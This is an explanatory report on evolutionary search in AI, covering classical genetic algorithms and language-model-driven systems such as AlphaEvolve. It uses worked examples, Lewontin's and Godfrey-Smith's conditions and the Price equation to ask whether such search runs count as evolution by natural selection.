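# Evolutionary search as a route to artificial intelligence: does it meet the conditions for evolution?

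## What evolutionary search is and how it is used to build AI

Evolutionary search is a method of solving problems by computer. A program makes many variants of a possible solution, measures how well each one does, keeps the better ones and makes the next variants from those. Each variant is called a candidate, and it can be a list of numbers, a circuit layout, a neural network, a computer program or the wording of a prompt. Engineers and computer scientists have used the method for more than half a century, and recently they have combined it with large language models, which write the variants.

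Evolutionary search is appealing as a route to artificial intelligence because people can run it without knowing how a good candidate would work, as long as they can measure whether one candidate does better than another. *Evolutionary Algorithm*, by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a sufficiently complex search with enough computing power might even produce a superintelligence, without the understanding needed to design one or the scanning equipment needed to copy a human brain. This hope is based on the fact that biological evolution produced intelligence, so it matters how similar evolutionary search is to biological evolution.

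### The search loop

A run begins with a population, the set of candidates from which the search can draw parents. The programmer generates the first candidates at random or takes them from known solutions (Sloss and Gustafson, 2019, *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review*).

The evaluator, a piece of code that the programmer usually supplies, then tests each candidate and returns a number as its score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a controller for a legged robot, where the score could be the distance the robot walks before it falls. Computer scientists usually call this number the candidate's fitness, but biologists use "fitness" to mean the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave. "Score" is the safer word for the evaluator's number, because a further rule has to determine how many offspring each candidate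 gets from its score.

The simplest rule for choosing parents is to take the few best candidates. Other rules give every candidate some chance of being chosen and better candidates a larger chance, so a mediocre candidate with one useful part may still pass it on.

A variation operator then turns the parents into new candidates. The two classical operators are mutation, which makes a random change to a copy of one parent, and recombination (or crossover), which joins parts of two parents.

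In the replacement step, new candidates take the place of old ones. Some searches replace the whole population at once, and each such round is called a generation. Others replace one or a few candidates at a time. Many carry the best candidates over unchanged, which is called elitism. Sloss and Gustafson also describe populations split into "islands" that evolve separately, with a few candidates occasionally moving from one to the next. The loop then returns to scoring and repeats until time or money runs out or some candidate is good enough.

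The population can be as small as one. *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026) describes the generic loop for a single current solution. The program varies the solution, scores the result, and uses an acceptance rule to decide whether the new version replaces the old. Because the rule may temporarily accept a worse version, the program separately records the best solution found so far.

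### One generation by hand

Suppose the task is to find a string of six bits with as many ones as possible, so a string's score is its number of ones. The initial population is four random strings, A to D. The search takes the two highest-scoring strings as parents, cuts both in the middle and swaps their second halves to make two children. Each bit of a child then has a one-in-six chance of flipping.

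| Candidate | String | Score | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 010010 | 2 | Loses its place to E |
| B | 110100 | 3 | Becomes a parent and stays |
| C | 001011 | 3 | Becomes a parent and stays |
| D | 000100 | 1 | Loses its place to F |
| E | 111011 | 5 | Child: front of B, back of C, third bit flipped |
| F | 001000 | 1 | Child: front of C, back of B, fourth bit flipped |

Before mutation, E was 110011, with four ones, and a lucky flip gave it a fifth. F was 001100, and its flip removed a one. The new population is B, C, E and F. The best score has risen from 3 to 5 and the average from 2.25 to 3. The table also shows why score and fitness differ, because A scored twice as high as D but neither left any offspring.

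In the next round E will be a parent. If the search copies E and mutates the copy at the same rate, the chance of reaching 111111 is about one in 15, compared with one in 64 for a fresh random string. The gap is much larger for longer strings. A random string of 100 bits is all ones about once in 10³⁰ tries, while a copy of a string with 99 ones becomes all ones about once in 270 tries if each bit has a one in 100 chance of flipping. Selection over many rounds, each starting from what the previous round kept, is called cumulative selection, and it provides most of the method's power in this example.

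This example is easy because each correct bit raises the score by itself. If the evaluator gave a point only to the complete string, the search would have no higher-scoring candidates to build on and would do no better than guessing.

### The main families

Researchers developed several versions of the loop separately, and the original names are still used even though modern systems mix them. The versions differ mostly in what a candidate is.

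Genetic algorithms work on strings, often of fixed length, as in the example above. Each position stands for a variable or a design choice, and the search relies heavily on recombination.

In genetic programming, the candidates are computer programs. The classical form stores a program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and inputs at the tips. Recombination cuts a branch from one tree and attaches it to another, so programs can grow or shrink during the run.

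Evolution strategies search over lists of continuous numbers, such as the lengths and angles of a machine part. Mutation adds a small random amount, usually drawn from a bell curve, to each number. Many versions adjust the typical size of that amount during the run.

Neuroevolution applies the loop to neural networks. Its best-known algorithm is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. NEAT changes both the connections in a network and their strengths, or weights. *Generative NeuroEvolution for Deep Learning* (2013) describes how NEAT searches through increasingly complex networks, so nobody has to choose the right size beforehand.

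*Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) describes one such search, which starts with 150 agents, each with a small network. Every agent first trains on its task for 1,000 episodes by reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward. Its score is its average reward over 100 further episodes, with random seeds it did not train on. The best 15 agents become parents. The best two stay in the population, and 148 offspring fill the other places. The offspring inherit their parents' networks as they were before training, so they do not inherit what their parents learned.

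### Origins

The idea is as old as the field of AI. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and he compared the search for a good one to evolution. The machine's structure would correspond to the hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this to go faster than evolution, partly because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness would not have to wait for a random mutation to fix it. In the early 1960s Lawrence Fogel, in the United States, bred small abstract machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence, because he considered prediction a core part of intelligence. His book with Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh, *Artificial Intelligence through Simulated Evolution*, followed in 1966. John Holland, at the University of Michigan,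 developed genetic algorithms and set out their theory in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975). Ingo Rechenberg, an engineer in Berlin, and his colleagues created evolution strategies while studying shapes in a stream of air. They made random adjustments to physical models and kept the ones that lowered the drag.

### Language models as the source of variation

Programmers usually designed the variation operators of these older methods by hand, such as flipping a bit, swapping a branch or adding a random amount. In the form that has dominated work on program search in 2025 and 2026, a language model writes the changes instead. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "evolutionary coding agent" as a combination of a task with an evaluator that can run code, a population or archive of programs, one or more language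 models that write changes, and a procedure that selects which programs to use in the next round. The paper credits two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, with establishing the approach, and lists OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve among the open-source frameworks that extend it.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's setup and then its loop, which is six lines of code. The user provides a working program and marks the blocks that the system may change. The starting version can be as crude as functions that return a constant. The user also writes the evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better.

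Each pass through the loop starts at the program database, which stores earlier programs and their scores. The system draws one program from it as the parent and several others as "inspirations". The prompt sampler builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions and any background the user wants to add, such as equations or research papers. Given this prompt, a language model outputs an edit, which consists of a passage of the parent's code and the new code to replace it. The system applies the edit to the parent to produce the child program. The evaluator runs the child, and the system adds the child and its results to the database.

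Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier program with an accuracy of 0.796 and the current one with 0.862. The model's reply contains an explanation that the network is too small and an edit that adds layers and replaces the training procedure with a variant that keeps the network's weights small. A programmer might make the same edit and give the same reasons. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, stress that such mutations are "not random character flips" but changes that follow the syntax and draw on the logic of the parent program. A search can also request a particular kind of change. In *EvoX* (2026), the options are a local refinement, a structural redesign and an edit of any scope.

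The first version of AlphaEvolve used two models, the fast Gemini Flash for breadth of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro for depth (Google DeepMind, 2025). To save computing time, the evaluator can start with easy tests and drop a program that fails them. Even so, Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating a single new program.

Selection happens at the database. Its design borrows from island populations and from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts candidates into bins by some feature, such as program length, and keeps the best in each bin. A program can therefore survive by being the best in its bin, even if it is not the best overall. Accounts differ on which programs enter the database. Novikov and colleagues print a loop that adds every child, but they also write of storing the promising ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic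 Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a workflow in which only top-ranked, correct programs return to the database. Georgiev and colleagues add that parents are drawn from the better-scoring programs, so under any of these descriptions a high score improves a program's chance of having offspring.

A search for an object can vary programs that produce it instead of varying the object directly. Georgiev and colleagues take the case of a graph, a set of points with lines between them, that should have 50 points and as many lines as possible but no triangles or four-sided loops. A plain search would add or remove a line at random and keep the change if the score rose. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to edit a program that produces the graph. Each call to the model takes vastly more computation than adding a line, so the search may test thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. But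 it favours objects with a short description in code, and many of the best mathematical objects have one. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues use most, each candidate is itself a search routine with a time limit of, say, 100 seconds, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds. The routine can run millions of quick trials after a single edit by the language model.

FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from its language model, while AlphaEvolve changes files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). In that announcement, the payments company Klarna reports that its run explored nearly 6,000 programs in three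 weeks. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service includes the language models, the database and the prompt sampler, but customers supply the evaluator because what counts as better depends on their business.

### The contrast with gradient descent

The language models inside these systems came from a different process. A language model is a neural network with billions of weights, and developers train it by gradient descent. They feed it text, measure its error at predicting the next word or word fragment, and use calculus to work out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

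new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

Training repeats this many times on one network. It needs no population, and no candidates with different numbers of offspring. It also gets far more information from each step than evolutionary search does. In a network with a billion weights, one calculation gives a slope for every weight, while an evolutionary search may get a single score for a whole candidate.

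However, gradient descent works only where such slopes exist. A computer program has none, because nobody can change a line of code by a thousandth and see how the result shifts. Evolutionary search needs only the score, so Sloss and Gustafson describe most of its algorithms as derivative-free. The distinction is not sharp, because some evolution strategies score many small random changes to one set of weights and average the results into an estimate of the slope.

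In practice people nest one process inside the other. AlphaEvolve can run without further training of its language models. Chacón Sartori and colleagues point out that a model's weights do not change between calls, so anything the search has found must reach the model through the next prompt. The database does change during the run, and the programs in it may themselves use gradient descent. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), starting from a standard gradient-based routine. After fifteen mutations, one version had a different optimiser, a different starting point and a much longer error function. The work produced a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for the standard method of this type. AlphaEvolve has also sped up part of the training of the language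 models it uses.

### Three questions that people confuse

When people ask whether AI evolves, they may be asking about a single run of evolutionary search, about the AI industry, or about AI that copies itself.

In a single run, which lasts hours or weeks, the population is the set of candidates in the computer's memory. People write the evaluator and can stop the loop. Lehman and colleagues regard digital systems of this general kind as real instances of evolution, not just simulations of it. Whether they are right depends on what evolution requires and on whether edits by a language model or goals set by a person disqualify the process.

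Across the AI industry, the population would be the models and products that companies release, imitate and withdraw, and customers and investors would do much of the selecting. A company can take part in this process without running an evolutionary search, and most language models get their weights from gradient descent.

Self-copying AI would be different, because the copies could multiply without anyone scoring them. The most similar existing systems are the digital organisms of artificial-life research. Lehman and colleagues describe these as programs that compete for processor time or storage space to copy their own code, with no explicit target. The programs that copy themselves successfully become common.

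Some systems seem to fit more than one category. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) groups FunSearch and AlphaEvolve with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code and the successful changes pass to later versions. The paper presents these systems as steps towards "agent-directed evolution", where an AI would decide for itself how widely to search. For now, researchers choose the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests and control its search loop, so it is an evolutionary search whose candidates are agents.

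The rest of this report is mainly about whether a single search run is evolution. It covers the industry and self-copying AI only where an author's argument depends on them. A search run is also the easiest of these cases to examine, because the computer can record every parent, child and score.

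## The conditions for evolution by natural selection

Biologists and philosophers have often tried to give a short list of the conditions a process must meet to be evolution by natural selection. They use these lists to teach the theory, to defend it, and to decide whether it applies outside biology, for example to cultural change. The lists share three minimal conditions: members of a population vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants reproduce more than others. The lists differ in other ways, some of which affect whether a search run on a computer qualifies.

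### Four versions of the list

The best-known list of conditions comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who published several versions. In the 1970 version, fitness must be inherited, meaning that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who also do. By 1978, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* points out, he required the varying traits to be inherited instead. John Endler gave a more elaborate list in *Natural Selection in the Wild* (1986), and Mark Ridley included one in his textbook *Evolution* (1996).

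| Version | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewontin, 1970 | Individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour | Parents' contribution to future generations correlates with their offspring's | Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates |
| Lewontin, from 1978 | The same | Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals | Different variants leave different numbers of offspring, immediately or in later generations |
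| Endler, 1986 | Individuals differ in some trait | Parents and offspring have a consistent relationship in that trait, at least partly independent of a shared environment | The trait has a consistent relationship with mating, fertility or survival |
| Ridley, 1996 | Members of the population differ in their characters | Offspring tend to resemble their parents | Individuals with some heritable characters have more offspring on average |

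Ridley also lists reproduction as a separate, fourth condition.

Fitness itself does not have to be heritable. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) shows this with an example in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. Suppose the tall members of one generation have more offspring than the short ones, and children tend to have their parents' height. The next generation will be taller on average, even if everyone in it reproduces equally, so that the children of tall parents inherit no advantage. Similarly, if the user of an evolutionary search replaced the evaluator after one round, a feature that the old evaluator rewarded could still have spread during that round.

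Endler's phrase about a shared environment excludes cases where offspring resemble their parents only because both grew up in the same conditions. For example, tall plants on rich soil may have tall seedlings only because the seeds fall on the same soil. If seeds from short plants would grow just as tall there, extra reproduction by the tall plants will not make the population taller.

The lists also differ in how they treat luck. Endler and Ridley require a systematic link between a trait and success, but Lewontin's later list requires only that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Godfrey-Smith describes two cases that meet this looser condition. In one, individuals with a higher value of some trait have more offspring purely by accident, which biologists call drift. In the other, a trait that has no effect spreads because it tends to occur together with a useful one.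 A pointless comment in a computer program could spread this way by being copied along with a good algorithm. To exclude both cases, Godfrey-Smith says that a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait help cause the differences in reproduction.

### Recipes and summaries

Lewontin wrote that his three conditions were necessary as well as sufficient. Godfrey-Smith thinks that claims like this confuse a recipe, which gives conditions that will produce evolution by natural selection, with a summary, which gives conditions for a process to be a case of it. He compares this to the difference between the conditions for becoming pregnant and the conditions for being pregnant. Authors usually want one list to serve as both recipe and summary, but he argues that no short list can do so.

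A recipe has to guarantee change, which is possible only under restrictive assumptions. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a textbook chapter by Godfrey-Smith, describes the simplest mathematical model of this kind, the replicator dynamics. A large population contains two types, A and B. All individuals reproduce at the same time, without sex, and then die. Every offspring is an exact copy of its parent. If p is the share of type A, and W_A and W_B are the average numbers of offspring that the two types leave, the share of A in the next generation is

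p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B)

If A makes up half the population and leaves two offspring for every one that B leaves, A's share rises to two thirds. This prediction is exact only under assumptions that almost no real population meets.

When inheritance is imperfect, a population can meet all three of Lewontin's conditions without changing. The chapter adapts an example by the philosopher Robert Brandon, which starts with two large and two small individuals. The large ones leave three offspring between them, two large and one small, while the small ones leave one small offspring. Size varies, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and large individuals reproduce more. Yet the next generation again has two large and two small members, because the small offspring of a large parent offsets the higher reproduction of large individuals.

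Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper has a less obvious case with six individuals. Three have a trait value of 1 and three have a value of 2. Five of the six leave one offspring each, with the same value as the parent. The sixth, which has a value of 2, leaves seven offspring, four with a value of 2 and three with a value of 1. Individuals with the higher value reproduce more on average, and their offspring have higher values on average, but the population's average stays at 1.5. The individual that reproduces most passes on its trait less reliably than the others. An evolutionary search could have this problem if its best program were also the one that edits were most likely to break.

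He concludes that anyone writing such a list must choose between covering every case and predicting change, so he offers one formulation for each purpose. His summary describes evolution by natural selection as change in a population due to heritable variation that causes different rates of reproduction. He uses the word "rates" to include variants that leave the same number of offspring but sooner. His recipe applies to a single trait in a population whose generations do not overlap. The trait must vary, it must covary with the number of offspring partly because it affects reproduction, and offspring must inherit the variation without a bias in one direction. Neither formulation requires variation to be random or excludes selection by people.

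The summary is the right test of whether a search run is evolution, but not of whether the run will improve its candidates. As the six-individual case shows, a run may fail to improve its candidates even if they vary, resemble their parents and have unequal numbers of offspring.

### Deaths without births

Godfrey-Smith uses a case he calls "culling" to test whether differences in survival are enough for evolution by natural selection. A population contains types A and B, and B individuals are worse at fighting off disease. Over a period in which no individuals reproduce, B individuals die at a higher rate, so A's share of the population grows.

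This is not evolution by natural selection under Lewontin's later list or Ridley's, because there are no offspring. Endler's list and Lewontin's 1970 list allow differences in survival to count as differences in fitness. But if deaths alone were enough, inheritance would not be necessary, since A's share can grow without A passing anything to a new generation.

The case arguably still counts as evolution, because selective deaths change gene frequencies, and textbooks often define evolution as such change, following the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky. The usual reply is that the change must be across generations, so one has to wait until the survivors reproduce. Godfrey-Smith points out that this requirement is hard to apply to a human population, for example, because births happen all the time and one whole generation never replaces another at a single moment. Any choice of a shortest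 period over which evolution can occur is therefore arbitrary.

He prefers not to look for an exact minimum. The clearest cases of evolution by natural selection include reproduction and last for many generations, and processes deserve the name less the further they are from these cases. His summary excludes change that comes only from deaths, but he presents this as a choice about where to draw the line in a grey area.

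Best-of-n sampling is the computing equivalent of culling. A program makes n independent attempts at a task and keeps the best one, with no further generations. For example, a language model might write 1,000 solutions, and a test might eliminate 999 of them. The remaining solution could be excellent, but by Godfrey-Smith's summary no evolution has taken place, because no solution had offspring. AlphaEvolve's loop differs because it uses high-scoring programs as parents for new ones.

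### Do offspring have to be copies?

Some theorists define natural selection in terms of copying instead of Lewontin's three conditions. Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" for anything that is copied, and the philosopher David Hull narrowed it to an entity that passes on its structure directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) explains the idea with a herd of deer in which the faster animals escape predators. The genes that make deer fast are the replicators. The deer are "vehicles" in Dawkins's terms and "interactors" in Hull's, because their encounters with the environment determine which genes spread. Dawkins holds that natural selection occurs wherever replicators affect their own chances of being copied and can have an unlimited line of descendants.

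Godfrey-Smith argues that selection does not need replicators. Parents and offspring only have to be more similar to each other than randomly chosen members of the two generations are. Selection can therefore increase average height in a population where no two individuals are ever exactly the same height. He also points to sexual reproduction, in which a child of two different parents is not a copy of either. In his view, selection could work on such a population even without gene-like copying.

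He developed this view in a 2009 book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. In a symposium on the book, published under the same title, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) defend replicators in several ways. The philosopher Kim Sterelny accepts that some evolution can happen without them. But complex adaptations require many small improvements, and each has to persist long enough for others to build on it. That requires very accurate inheritance, and Sterelny proposes that every feasible kind of accurate inheritance depends on replication, directly or indirectly.

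The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks why evolution without clear replicators should count against the replicator theory, since its supporters could treat such cases as marginal. He also asks for a mechanism that would make tall parents have tall children without containing a hidden replicator. The biologist David Queller agrees with Godfrey-Smith that accurate replicators are not essential, and suggests that Dawkins could treat whole organisms as loose but good-enough replicators. Godfrey-Smith replies that this would not suit Dawkins, whose theory is about persisting entities that compete. A child of two parents combines lineages, so it is hard to describe as the continuation of one entity.

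Godfrey-Smith's argument is convincing as a claim about minimal conditions, and even the critics in the symposium mostly accept it. Sterelny's argument is about what it takes to build something complicated, so the two are compatible. For evolutionary search, Godfrey-Smith's argument means that a child program does not have to preserve any passage of its parent exactly, as long as it is more similar to its parent than to other programs. Sterelny notes that accurate inheritance seems to need complex machinery, which makes the origin of life hard to explain. This is less of a problem for evolutionary search, because a computer can copy files without errors before the search starts.

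### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions do not say how much of a change comes from selection. An equation that George Price published in 1970 divides the change in a trait's average into two parts:

ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Here Z is a number that describes each parent, such as its height. In an evolutionary search, it could be a program's length or score. ΔZ̄ is the average Z among the offspring minus the average Z among the parents. Relative fitness, w, is a parent's number of offspring divided by the average number for all the parents.

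Cov(w, Z), often called the selection term, is the covariance of relative fitness and the trait. It is positive if parents with high values of Z tend to have more offspring. E_w(ΔZ) is the transmission term. ΔZ is the difference between a parent's value and the average value of its offspring, and E_w(ΔZ) is the average of these differences over all parents, with more weight given to parents with more offspring.

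For example, four candidates might have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with the score as the trait. The two weakest have no offspring, the next has one, and the best has three.

| Score (Z) | Offspring | Relative fitness (w) | w × Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| **Average** 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.75 |

The covariance is the average of w × Z minus the product of the average of w and the average of Z, or 3.75 − (1 × 2.5) = 1.25. If every child had the same score as its parent, the average score would therefore rise by 1.25.

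Now suppose that a bad mutation gives one child of the best candidate a score of 3 instead of 4, and the other children match their parents. The four children score 3, 4, 4 and 3. On average they score 0.25 below their parents, so the transmission term is −0.25. The total change is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1.0, so the average score rises from 2.5 to 3.5.

If the transmission term had been −1.25, selection would have been just as strong but the average would not have changed. The two terms cancel in this way for the large and small individuals. If large counts as 2 and small as 1, the selection term is 0.25 and the transmission term is −0.25.

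The transmission term can also be positive. If each of the four candidates has exactly one child, and a language model makes every child score one point higher than its parent, the average again rises by 1.0, but the selection term is zero. Under Godfrey-Smith's summary, only change beyond what the inheritance system would produce alone counts as evolution by natural selection, so this improvement would not qualify. A rising average score is therefore not enough to show that a search is evolving.

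The equation describes a change without explaining its cause. If the best candidate had three children through a lucky draw, the numbers in the table would be the same. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggests separating selection from luck by splitting each individual's number of offspring into an expected number and a deviation from it. Godfrey-Smith objects that an individual can have exactly the expected number of offspring by accident. Distinguishing selection from luck requires knowing how the outcome came about, and the equation doesn't contain that information.

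Okasha also argues for replacing Lewontin's conditions on inheritance and fitness with the single condition that parents with more offspring have offspring with higher values of the trait. Godfrey-Smith answers with a case in which all the parents have the same value, but those with more offspring happen to have offspring with higher values. This case satisfies Okasha's condition, but the trait cannot have affected which parents reproduced most, because the parents did not differ in it. Godfrey-Smith takes this as a reason to keep the parents' own traits in the definition.

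### Minimal and paradigm cases

The minimal conditions cover a very wide range of processes. Sterelny gives the example of the cells in a worker ant. The cells differ through mutation, their daughter cells resemble them, and some of the differences affect how readily they divide. They are clearly a population that can evolve by natural selection, but that evolution can produce very little.

Godfrey-Smith therefore distinguishes minimal cases from paradigm cases, which have further features that allow selection to build complex adaptations. He describes five such features, and a population can have each to a greater or lesser degree.

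| Feature | What a high value means | What happens when it is low |
|---|---|---|
| H: fidelity of heredity | Offspring closely resemble their parents | Improvements disappear faster than they accumulate |
| V: abundance of variation | Members differ in many ways | Selection has little to work on |
| α: competition | One member's reproductive success reduces the chances of others | A successful variant has little effect on the rest |
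| C: smoothness of the fitness landscape | Similar members have similar fitness | The population gets stuck with poor designs |
| S: dependence on intrinsic traits | Success depends on a member's own make-up | Success depends mostly on luck or location |

Queller explains the scheme by giving each of its five features a value between zero and one. In paradigm cases, all five values are close to one. He adds that fidelity can be too high, since a population that makes only perfect copies gets no new variation. Nobody has a good way to measure all five features, and Queller values them mainly as tools for thinking about selection.

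A search over strings of bits shows why fidelity matters. If each bit of a 100-bit string has a 1% chance of flipping, about 37% of copies have no errors. If the chance is 10%, only about one copy in 38,000 is error-free, and a good string will usually lose its advantage when it reproduces.

The evaluator described earlier that rewards only the complete string is an extreme case of a landscape that is not smooth.

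To explain the fifth feature, Godfrey-Smith compares two almost identical animals, one of which is struck by lightning while the other has a large family. Their difference in reproduction has nothing to do with how they are built. In an evolutionary search, a robot controller might score well because it happened to get an easy test course. Selecting it would then do little to guide the search toward good controllers.

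Critics have questioned parts of the list. Sterelny says α does not fit a large forest well, because each tree competes with its neighbours but has almost no effect on a tree a kilometre away. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends competition as a core feature of paradigm cases but argues that the account of populations needs another element.

Sterelny's main objection concerns S, the extent to which differences in reproduction depend on intrinsic traits. Beavers with better dams and lodges had more offspring, and selection over many generations improved these structures. But living in a well-protected lodge is a relation between a beaver and its surroundings, so it is not an intrinsic trait. Sterelny thinks it matters more whether the causes that make offspring resemble their parents are intrinsic. Beavers can reliably rebuild a good lodge in each generation, whereas an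 animal born on favourable ground is just lucky. His version also fits software better, because a program often performs well only with particular libraries or hardware. If its offspring run in the same set-up, selection can still improve how they use it.

### What it means to meet the minimal conditions

The six-bit search in the previous section meets the minimal conditions with only four strings and two children. The strings vary, and only two of them have offspring. The children match their parents at an average of 3 positions out of 6, and match the strings that did not reproduce at an average of 2.5. With so few strings, that gap could easily be due to chance, but recombination makes some resemblance likely because, before mutation, all of a child's bits come from its parents.

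One objection to using the minimal conditions as a test is that a pencil-and-paper exercise and the cells of an ant both pass, so we learn little from AlphaEvolve passing too. Theorists have applied natural selection even more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on natural selection mentions cultural ideas, the immune system and phenomena in quantum mechanics. Evolution produced eyes and brains, but that is no reason to expect similar results from everything on that list.

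Dennett responds, in his review of Godfrey-Smith's book, by giving up the search for a sharp boundary. He thinks philosophers are too attached to definitions without exceptions, and he recommends "Darwinism about Darwinism", a phrase he credits to Glenn Adelson. On this view, some populations are more Darwinian than others, and the intermediate cases are worth studying for themselves, just as therapsids, the animals between early reptiles and mammals, were as real as either group. Dennett cares less about whether viruses are alive than about which features they share with bacteria and with humans. But he also thinks too much tolerance is dangerous, and he welcomes Godfrey-Smith's wish to set limits so that the approach does not turn into "pluralistic mush".

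Dennett concedes in reply that meeting the minimal conditions shows little about a process, and he is more interested in how the process compares with paradigm cases. But that comparison is not a complete guide to what a process can produce. Sterelny gives the example of bullhorn acacias and the ants that live in them. The trees provide hollow structures for the ants, which protect the trees from plant-eating animals. This partnership is complex and well adapted, but it is at best a marginal member of an evolving population, because a tree and its ants reproduce separately.

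Godfrey-Smith replies that the trees and the ants are each good cases of evolving populations, and that each evolved with the other as part of its environment. So selection can produce a complex whole without acting on a population of such wholes. Evolutionary search can do this too, by evolving the parts of a system in separate populations and scoring them by how well they work together. If we judged such a search only by whether the complete system has offspring, we would miss the evolution of its parts.

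## Variation: whether it must be random

The usual lists of conditions require a population to vary, but they do not specify how the variation must arise. Many people describe evolution as random mutation followed by natural selection. A language model that reads a program and repairs a fault in it is not mutating the program at random. If evolution needs random variation, AlphaEvolve and similar systems do not qualify.

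### What biologists mean by "random"

Vasylenko and Livnat (2026), in *An abstract model of nonrandom, non-Lamarckian mutation in evolution*, explain that a mutation is random if it is accidental, meaning that its causes are unrelated to its effects on the organism. Mesoudi (2011), in *Cultural Evolution*, expresses the same idea by saying that beneficial mutations are no more likely to arise when an organism needs them than when it does not. Such variation is also called "blind". Random mutations still have causes, such as copying errors and radiation, and some changes to DNA happen much more often than others.

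Variation is directed when it produces improvements more often than random changes would. An operator can achieve this through a fixed bias that happens to suit the task or by using information about what the task rewards. Suppose mutation in the six-bit search turns 0s into 1s more often than 1s into 0s. This bias helps if the score is the number of ones, but it would do harm if the user changed the evaluator to count zeros. Only an operator that used such information would behave differently after that change.

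A process can be Darwinian even if its variation has fixed biases. Evolving Thoughts' *Darwinian evolution for culture* calls it a fallacy to think that all possible variants must be equally probable, since selection works on whichever variants arise. But biases can affect the direction of evolution. Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, writes that the Modern Synthesis, a mid-twentieth-century theory, treated evolution as a shift in the frequencies of existing gene variants and did not count new mutations among its causes. Stoltzfus thinks it is now clear that long-term evolution depends on how mutation introduces new variants.

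### The argument over a randomness condition

"Does Culture Evolve?" (1999), by the historian Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin, criticizes Darwinian theories of culture. Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, cites it as one account that requires variation to be random. Lewontin's own well-known lists of conditions do not include this requirement.

A distinction Lewontin drew elsewhere helps explain why someone might add the condition that variation be random. A population's evolution is "variational" if it changes because some members leave more offspring than others, and "transformational" if it changes because every member goes through a similar change, as stars do when they age. If new members of a population arrive already improved, the population can get better without much sorting among them. Whatever produced the variants would then explain their good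 design, whereas Darwin's theory is appealing because it explains good design without assuming a source of good designs.

Godfrey-Smith rejects the condition that variation must be random. He thinks selection can act on variation that is directional, or even directed towards what is useful, although selection may then explain less of the result. In *Evolution and Natural Selection* he treats undirected variation as one of several features that make a process more Darwinian. Others are that small improvements can accumulate and that successful variants spread by reproducing.

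His position is better for deciding what counts as evolution. Plant breeders have used radiation to cause random mutations in seeds, and they can now edit chosen genes instead. Either way, if they sow seed from the best plants each year, heritable differences between the plants cause differences in reproduction. Fracchia and Lewontin's condition is more useful as a warning about explanation, because a process can include selection even when most of its success comes from something else.

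The psychologist Donald Campbell gave blind variation a much larger role. In a 1960 article he argued that creative thought, like other ways of gaining knowledge, depends on "blind variation and selective retention". A person produces ideas without knowing which will work, tests them, and keeps the successful ones. The philosopher Karl Popper had a similar view of science, in which researchers propose bold theories and then try to refute them.

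The main objection is that people do more than guess and check. Godfrey-Smith accepts that evolution by natural selection built human brains, and that perhaps nothing else could have. But brains can reason and plan, so they can improve an idea without testing every version of it. Campbell answered that such shortcuts are themselves products of earlier blind variation and selection. Godfrey-Smith accepts a moderate version of this claim, that variation and selection must occur somewhere in the history of any system that can adapt.

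The moderate claim does little to settle whether a search run is evolution. A language model learned to write code from examples by human programmers, whose brains evolved. That history includes plenty of selection, but the selection happened before the run began and would have been the same if the model had written one program and stopped.

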